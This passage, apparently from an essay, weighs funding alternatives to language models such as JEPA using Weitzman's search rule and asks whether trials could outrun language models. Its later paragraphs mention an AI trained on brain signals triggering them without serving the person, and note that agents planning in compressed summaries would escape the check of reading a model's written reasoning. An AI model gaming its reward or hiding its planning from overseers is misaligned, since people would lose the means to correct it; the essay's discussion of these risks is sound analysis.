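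Progress in language models weakens the financial case for alternatives even if they are as promising as before. Under Weitzman's rule, a trial with a z of 750 is worth running when the best result in hand is worth 100, but not when it is worth 800. An investor should therefore compare an alternative with the language models that will exist when it is ready, not with today's. Transformer raises the possibility that language models will reach human-level AI before any alternative matures. Much of the payoff from the alternatives would then disappear, although a better world model could still be useful in a system built around a language model.

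A fair trial could directly test the claim that JEPA systems need less experience to learn. Researchers could give a JEPA system and a language-model system the same new physical tasks, with 1, 10 and 100 hours of practice, and also count each system's earlier training. They could then repeat the comparison with larger versions of both. If the JEPA system needed as much practice as the language-model system at every size, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's main argument. Losing on a language benchmark would be much weaker evidence, because the design isn't supposed to make language tasks easier.

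### Risks that a payoff estimate leaves out

All these calculations leave out the harm that a successful trial can do. One critic of AE Studio's agenda objected that people usually judge a neglected idea by its potential benefit, how few people work on it and how solvable it seems, and forget to ask whether success might make matters worse. The critic's example was training AI on signals from people's brains. A system trained to produce a certain brain signal might find ways to trigger it without doing anything the person would want.

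In a footnote, Weitzman notes that the β in the equation for delays can also stand for the probability that a trial avoids a catastrophe that would end the search and wipe out every reward. If the neglected option has a 1% chance of such a catastrophe, its z falls from 750 to about 497. With a 10% chance, z falls to 110, which is still above the familiar option's 90, so a funder following the model would try the neglected option first even though the trial is five times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to succeed.

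The equation allows this because it counts the rewards the searcher would lose in an accident but not the harm to anyone else. If the accident did 10,000 worth of harm to outsiders, a 10% chance of it would be an expected loss of 1,000, against an expected gain of 15. Adding that loss to the cost of the trial would rule the trial out, but funders have little reason to add it when other people bear the harm.

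The extra risks of alternatives to language models include losing safety methods that depend on language. Developers can read much of what a language model writes while it works on a problem, although this check is becoming less reliable. An agent that plans with JEPA's compressed summaries wouldn't have to write anything down, so its developers would need another way to find out what it was planning to do. The estimate should include the cost of developing and testing that method, along with the cost of chips and data.
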